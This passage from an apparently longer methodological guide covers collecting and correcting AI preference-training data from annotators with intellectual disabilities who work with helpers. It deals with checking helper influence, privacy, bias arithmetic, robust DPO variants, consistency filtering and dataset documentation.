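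The right to withdraw needs clear limits. The Transmitter reports that a journal was due to publish a message-passing study in 2018, until a mother who had served as her son's facilitator revoked her consent, saying that her identity had been compromised. The study had aimed to recruit several people but ended up with one, and she had told others that she was taking part. According to its abstract, it found no evidence of authentic communication. Her complaint may well have been reasonable, since anonymity is hard to keep with one participant. But if helpers can withdraw after hearing a bad result, the published results will be more favorable than the full set. A developer can set a withdrawal deadline that falls before anyone learns the outcome, and should not promise anonymity in a care home where everyone knows who helps whom.

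### After a failed check

When a helper fails the check, the developer should first suspect the test. The helper may have been able to see the annotator's screen, or somebody may have mixed up the columns. With a 5% threshold, about one in 20 helpers who influenced nobody will also fail by chance. A second set of probes usually settles whether the helper influenced the answers, and until then the developer should keep answers given with that helper out of the training data.

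If the result holds, the developer should try changing the help before excluding the annotator. The helper can take her hand away, put the cards on a stand or sit out of sight. Somebody else can help, or the annotator can use larger buttons or judge one reply at a time. Jaswal Lab, which defends letterboards, recommends gradually reducing the assistant's involvement until nobody holds the board. An annotator may need much less help than he has been getting, like most of the Finnish children, who could point to pictures unaided. The developer should run probes for each new arrangement, because it can introduce new influence.

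The annotator may still have preferences even if the check fails. With an h of 0.40, the helper did not determine the side in about three answers out of five, and some of those may be real choices. Even an h of 1 would show only that his preferences weren't recorded with this helper on this task. The file should therefore read "authorship not established", not "no preference" or "unable to judge".

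The people involved may care about the result far more than the developer does. Saloviita and colleagues excused one child from most of the tests because the child's mother highly valued the facilitated messages, and school staff worried about how further negative evidence would affect her. When the researchers reported their findings, one school stopped using FC and the other kept using it as before. A developer should decide before the first probe who will hear the result and who will be available to discuss it with the family.

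The result also shouldn't decide how someone communicates outside the project. In the same issue as Prizant's article, the lawyer Nicole Reimann describes *Le Pape v. Lower Merion School District*, a case about a student whose school refused to let him use a letterboard. A US appeals court held that a reasonable jury could find the school had broken disability law by denying him his preferred method without providing an effective alternative. A developer who finds that a letterboard doesn't produce usable preference data can leave those answers out, but shouldn't ask the care home to take the board away.

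## Analysing assisted answers and training on them

When a helper fails a check, the developer has to find every answer that helper was involved in. This is impossible with a standard training file, because each line has only a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected one. The interviewer's notes on each pair therefore have to stay attached to the answers.

### What to store with each answer

| Field | Private file | Public file |
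|---|---|---|
| Annotator | P07 | A new random code, or nothing |
| Helper | H03 | A new random code, if she assisted several annotators |
| Relation to the annotator | Sister | Relative |
| Kind of help | Explained "receptionist" | Explained a word |
| Who expressed the choice | He pointed, she said which card | Helper interpreted a gesture |
| Check results | 26 of 40 probes matched | Totals for the whole project |
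| Session, position in session, left-right order | All three | Position and order |

Fifteen annotators are too few for anyone to be anonymous. Three kinds of relation, four kinds of help and two genders make 24 combinations, so many annotators would probably be the only person with their combination. Anyone who knows the care home could then look up what a particular resident chose.

Gao and colleagues avoided user profiles, arguing that building them for people with intellectual disabilities is unethical and in many jurisdictions illegal. A log of help mostly describes the session, but an entry such as "his sister held his arm" also describes the person, so a developer should check the local law before keeping one. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, recommend treating annotators' codes and any estimate of their bias as personal data. Helpers deserve the same protection, because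 an estimate that helper H03 pushes residents towards long replies is a claim about how a care worker does her job.

Removing the codes, however, limits what outsiders can analyse. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many open preference datasets include no annotator identities, and it used the position of each annotation as a substitute. Position may capture differences in scoring style, but it can't show that the same care worker sat beside nine annotators. A reasonable compromise is to keep a public file without the codes and a private file with them, and have the developer run analyses on the private file for outsiders who ask.

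Some sensitive fields about annotators may be unnecessary. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) predicted how offensive individual annotators would find a text on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.88 using the text alone. Adding either annotators' demographic details or their answers to a short survey about their experiences online reduced it to 0.79. For supported annotators, asking "Do you usually read messages on your own?" might be more useful than recording a diagnosis.

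### Why the direction of errors matters

Suppose supported annotators would choose reply A over reply B 60% of the time without any influence, but 30% of their answers are corrupted. If the errors are random flips, A keeps 70% of its own votes and gains 30% of B's, so A's share is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54. If helpers decide those answers instead, and choose A only 20% of the time, A's share is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48.

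| | Share choosing A | Learned score gap | A's share after full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 30% random flips | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| Helpers decide 30% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |

Random flips weaken the preference for A, but the helpers reverse it.

The last column shows how training can magnify a small gap. It uses a formula that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies to another source of bias, annotator distress. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of producing A over B by e^(score gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the untuned model. The column assumes that the untuned model produces A and B equally often and that λ is 0.1, the value Gao and colleagues used in DPO. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal case.

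Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show why more data of the same kind doesn't help. The shift in the average is the share of affected answers times the size of the change, 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.60) = −0.12, so it doesn't depend on the number of answers. With 300 independent comparisons, the 48% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the developer would rightly be unsure which reply is better. With 30,000, the margin falls to 0.6 points, and the developer would be sure that it is B. They present distress as a hypothesis and have not measured it in real preference data, but the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the shift.

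Random labelling errors still harm training. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 0.804 on a standard test when a quarter of their training labels were random, 0.722 when three quarters were, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were. The decline is gentle partly because some random labels happen to be right. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a less reassuring result, that 10% more flipped labels could reduce a model's win rate by 30%.

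### Correcting the average

A developer who knows how often helpers decide, and what they choose, can work backwards. If q is the recorded share for A, h is the share of answers that helpers decide and b is how often they choose A, the annotators' own share is

$$p = \frac{q - hb}{1 - h}$$

In the example, this gives (0.48 − 0.06)/0.7 = 0.60, which is correct. The helpers' private choices give an estimate of b, and the two-screen probes give an estimate of h. The correction is very sensitive to h.

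| Estimate of h | Corrected share for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% |
| 0.15 | 53% |
| 0.30 (correct) | 60% |
| 0.45 | 71% |
| 0.60 | 90% |

With 160 probes, the 95% interval for an h of 0.30 runs from about 0.15 to 0.45, so the developer learns that A wins but not by how much. With 40 probes it runs from about 0 to 0.60, and even the winner is uncertain. If the developer also has the wrong value for b, and believes that the helpers choose A 40% of the time, the corrected share is only 51%.

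The formula also assumes that the answers helpers decide are a random sample. If helpers overrule one in five choices of A and no choices of B, the result is the same 48%. They change 12% of the answers, all in favor of B, and entering those two correct figures in the formula gives 55% instead of 60%.

Even a perfect correction repairs only the average. It doesn't show *which* answers the helpers decided, so it can't repair individual training pairs.

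### A term for each helper

Ferrara and colleagues add a bias term to the Bradley-Terry model for each annotator. The same idea can be adapted to separate an annotator's taste from a helper's push. For annotator i with helper j:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r_A - r_B + (a_i + t_j)(d_A - d_B)]}}$$

Here d is 1 if a reply has a chosen feature, such as being long, and 0 if it does not. The annotator's own taste for that feature is a, and the helper's push towards it is t. When both replies are long or both are short, the extra terms cancel and the choice depends only on the scores. Ferrara and colleagues did not test a helper term, so a project that uses one should first try it on simulated answers.

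Suppose a man chooses the longer reply in 50% of pairs when his sister helps and in 70% when a care worker does, and the two sets of pairs are otherwise similar. These shares correspond to 0 and 0.85 on the model's scale, so the care worker's term is 0.85 higher than the sister's. The care worker may be pushing him towards long replies, or his sister may be pushing him towards short ones. Ferrara and colleagues prove more generally that annotators' choices can show how biased they are relative to one another, but not the level of bias they all share. To estimate that level, the developer needs a baseline from other data, such as sessions in which some of the same annotators chose alone.

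The model also needs helpers who work with several annotators. If a mother helps only her son and he has no other helper, the data show only the combined effect of his taste and her influence. If a care worker helps ten annotators assigned to her at random, their tastes partly average out, and any way in which all ten differ from the other annotators is more likely to come from her. It is better still if each annotator also works with two or more helpers. Two care homes that share no helpers or annotators can't be compared in this way.

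In a small project, a helper may attend only six pairs, and if annotators chose the longer reply in all six, the best-fitting value of her term is infinite. A hierarchical model avoids this by treating the helpers' terms as draws from one distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives such a model for people who each make many comparisons, and *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used annotator-specific terms with clinicians' answers, partly to avoid overfitting. With only three helpers, though, the spread of the distribution of their terms is mostly a guess.

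Tests of the annotator version are encouraging. Ferrara and colleagues simulated 60 annotators who judged signed replies and on average favored those with women's names. Ordinary DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96, while the corrected version raised it only to about 0.55. They also used real judgments from 227 annotators who tended to favor longer replies. DPO lengthened the small model's replies by 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the correction removed about half of that increase.

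A single bias term shared by all annotators worked nearly as well as individual ones, so removing a shared bias doesn't always require identity codes. But a single term could harm supported annotators. By default, the method leaves the model with about as much of the feature as it had before preference training. If annotators with intellectual disabilities really find short replies clearer, the correction would remove much of that preference along with the helpers' influence. Ferrara and colleagues say that deciding how much of a shared taste counts as bias is a normative choice that can't be made from the labels.

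The developer also has to name the feature in advance, and a program has to be able to detect it, which is easy for length but hard for warmth. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one feature can make another worse. When Ferrara and colleagues tried an older length correction at its published strength, the replies shrank to 138 tokens but contained formatting more often than with ordinary DPO.

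### What noise-robust training assumes

Several versions of DPO are designed for unreliable labels. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced one of the best known, rDPO. It assumes that random errors flip every label with the same probability ε, which the developer knows and which is below one half. If L is the ordinary DPO loss, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{chosen, rejected}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{rejected, chosen})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

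For a single pair judged many times, this amounts to replacing the recorded share q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With 30% random flips, it recovers the true share, since (0.54 − 0.30)/0.4 = 0.60. If helpers caused the errors, it turns 48% into (0.48 − 0.30)/0.4 = 0.45, and the gap widens from −0.08 to −0.20. A developer who notices that 30% of the answers are unreliable and uses the robust method would make the model more confident of the wrong reply.

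The method also needs much more data when errors are common. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), so a flip rate of 30% requires about six times as many pairs to reach the same bound as with no flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation. HF4ATS may be far above that range. If each of its pairs had a true favorite that random errors sometimes flipped, the adults' average kappa of about 0.07 would imply a flip rate of about 37%.

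Newer methods let the flip rate vary between pairs. Xu and colleagues estimate each pair's rate from features such as the replies' average length and the size of the difference between them. These features are the same whichever reply the annotator chose, so the method can learn that errors are more common in pairs with long replies, but not that the errors favor the longer reply.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gives suspect pairs less weight. In simulations, its relative error was 0.026 lower than rDPO's when labels were flipped at random and 0.030 lower when the flips depended on features of the pair. Every method in that comparison was tuned on clean labels, which a project with supported annotators may not have. If helpers have influenced most of the answers about long replies, an annotator's own choice of a short one could look like the mistake.

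### Leaving out, down-weighting or modelling separately

Excluding an answer is safest when the helper has failed a check, or when the helper physically supported the annotator and nobody has tested which of them was choosing. But if people who need physical support prefer shorter replies than other annotators do, the remaining data will understate that preference.

Down-weighting keeps more people in the data but also keeps some of the bias. Suppose half the answers come from checked sessions, where 60% choose A, and half from sessions where helpers have reduced the share to 48%. The combined figure is 54%. If each answer from the second group counts a quarter as much, it rises to 57.6%. Down-weighting suits noisy answers, such as those from a tired annotator, better than answers biased in a known direction.

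A developer can see the difference by modelling the assisted answers separately. This means fitting one set of scores to the checked answers and another to the rest, then looking at the pairs on which the two sets disagree. If the disagreements mostly involve long replies, the developer knows to ask about length in the next session. A few hundred answers are enough to compare one or two features but far too few to train two useful reward models from scratch.

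Proxy answers could in principle be used for training if they were corrected. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a similar problem, using cheap labels from a teacher model whose scores are biased away from the true ones. The simplest correction takes the proxies' average and adds the average difference between annotators and proxies on pairs that both have judged. Suppose proxies judge 1,000 pairs and choose A in 45% of them. Annotators and proxies both judge another 100 pairs, and the annotators choose A 12 percentage points more often. The corrected estimate is 57%.

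If annotators and proxies agree on 70 of the 100 shared pairs, about as often as relatives were right in the medical studies, the 57% estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points. The annotators' 100 answers alone would have a margin of about 10, so adding the thousand proxy answers makes the estimate slightly less precise. A correction that gave the proxy answers less weight would avoid this loss but gain little. With 90% agreement, the margin would fall to about 7 points, so the method is worthwhile only with very good proxies.

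For most projects, it makes more sense to use proxy answers to evaluate finished models than to train on them. Even then, if someone tests twenty versions of a model and keeps the one that relatives like best, the relatives' preferences shape the product.

### Whom a consistency filter removes

Filtering by consistency, which looks like an easy alternative, improved two of three models in HF4ATS, but it can change what a dataset appears to show. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Some of that difference may come from the scale itself, because a person who rates nearly everything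 close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues favor excluding or down-weighting answers that reflect no real opinion, though they say it is unknown whether this improves reward models. They also found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in answers, so in their data this filtering did not obviously affect one group more than others. Among supported annotators, it probably would affect people who have trouble remembering or comparing two texts more than others, because those difficulties can make answers inconsistent.

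Suppose 60 of 100 annotators need a little help and 40 need a lot. The short reply is preferred by 55% of the first group and 80% of the second, so 65% prefer it overall. If the filter keeps 80% of the first group but only 30% of the second, 48 people remain from the first and 12 from the second. The share preferring the short reply falls to 60%, and the people who most need short replies fall from 40% of the annotators to 20%.

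Ordinary quality rules can have the same effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers and describes a common practice of selecting annotators by past accuracy, speed and agreement with others. The adults in HF4ATS would have done badly on speed and agreement. Zhang and colleagues asked for a written reason for 28% of choices in their main phase, and removed more than 350 annotators who failed multiple quality or performance checks. Suspected use of AI to write the reasons counted against annotators. This check is sensible for paid crowdworkers, but an annotator who writes with predictive text could fail it.

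A consistency filter can also exclude people for missing sessions. In HF4ATS, two of the fifteen adults could not attend the sessions with repeated pairs, so they had no kappa and could not be among the four "most consistent".

Removing individual answers is usually better than removing annotators. The developer can drop the pairs an annotator said he did not understand, or those from the last ten minutes of a session if his answers became unstable then, and keep the rest. If a filter removes annotators, the developer should count how many it removed at each level of support and report the main result with and without them.

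Coyne's distinction between annotators' roles helps here too. If annotators provide evidence about what a varied group prefers, the developer should keep the percentage choosing each reply instead of reducing it to a majority vote. The developer may also be right to give more weight to a group that the filter has made smaller, although the 12 people who remain may differ from the 28 it removed.

### What the documentation should disclose

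*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of documentation questions for datasets, asks whose perspectives the makers privileged and whose they screened out. For assisted preference data, the documentation should also give:

- how many people were eligible, how many received an invitation, and who refused on behalf of those who did not take part
- how many helpers there were, how they were related to the annotators, and how many answers each was present for, if publishing this would not identify anyone
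- the exact question, the rewordings that interviewers could use, and whether annotators could answer "the same" or "don't know"
- the share of answers with each kind of help, and the share in which someone else expressed or interpreted the choice
- which checks the project ran, with intervals, and which helpers it did not check
- how many answers and people it left out, for what reason and at what level of support
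- any correction or weighting, and the main result without it
- where proxy answers are stored, and whether any of them entered training

This can be short. An invented entry might read: "Fifteen adults gave 480 answers, 300 of them with one of five helpers present. In 22 of those 300, the helper interpreted a gesture. We left out 40 answers from one helper who failed a two-screen check, which removed one annotator entirely. The short reply won 61% of the remaining comparisons, and 58% with those 40 included. We did not test whether helpers influenced people through what they said."
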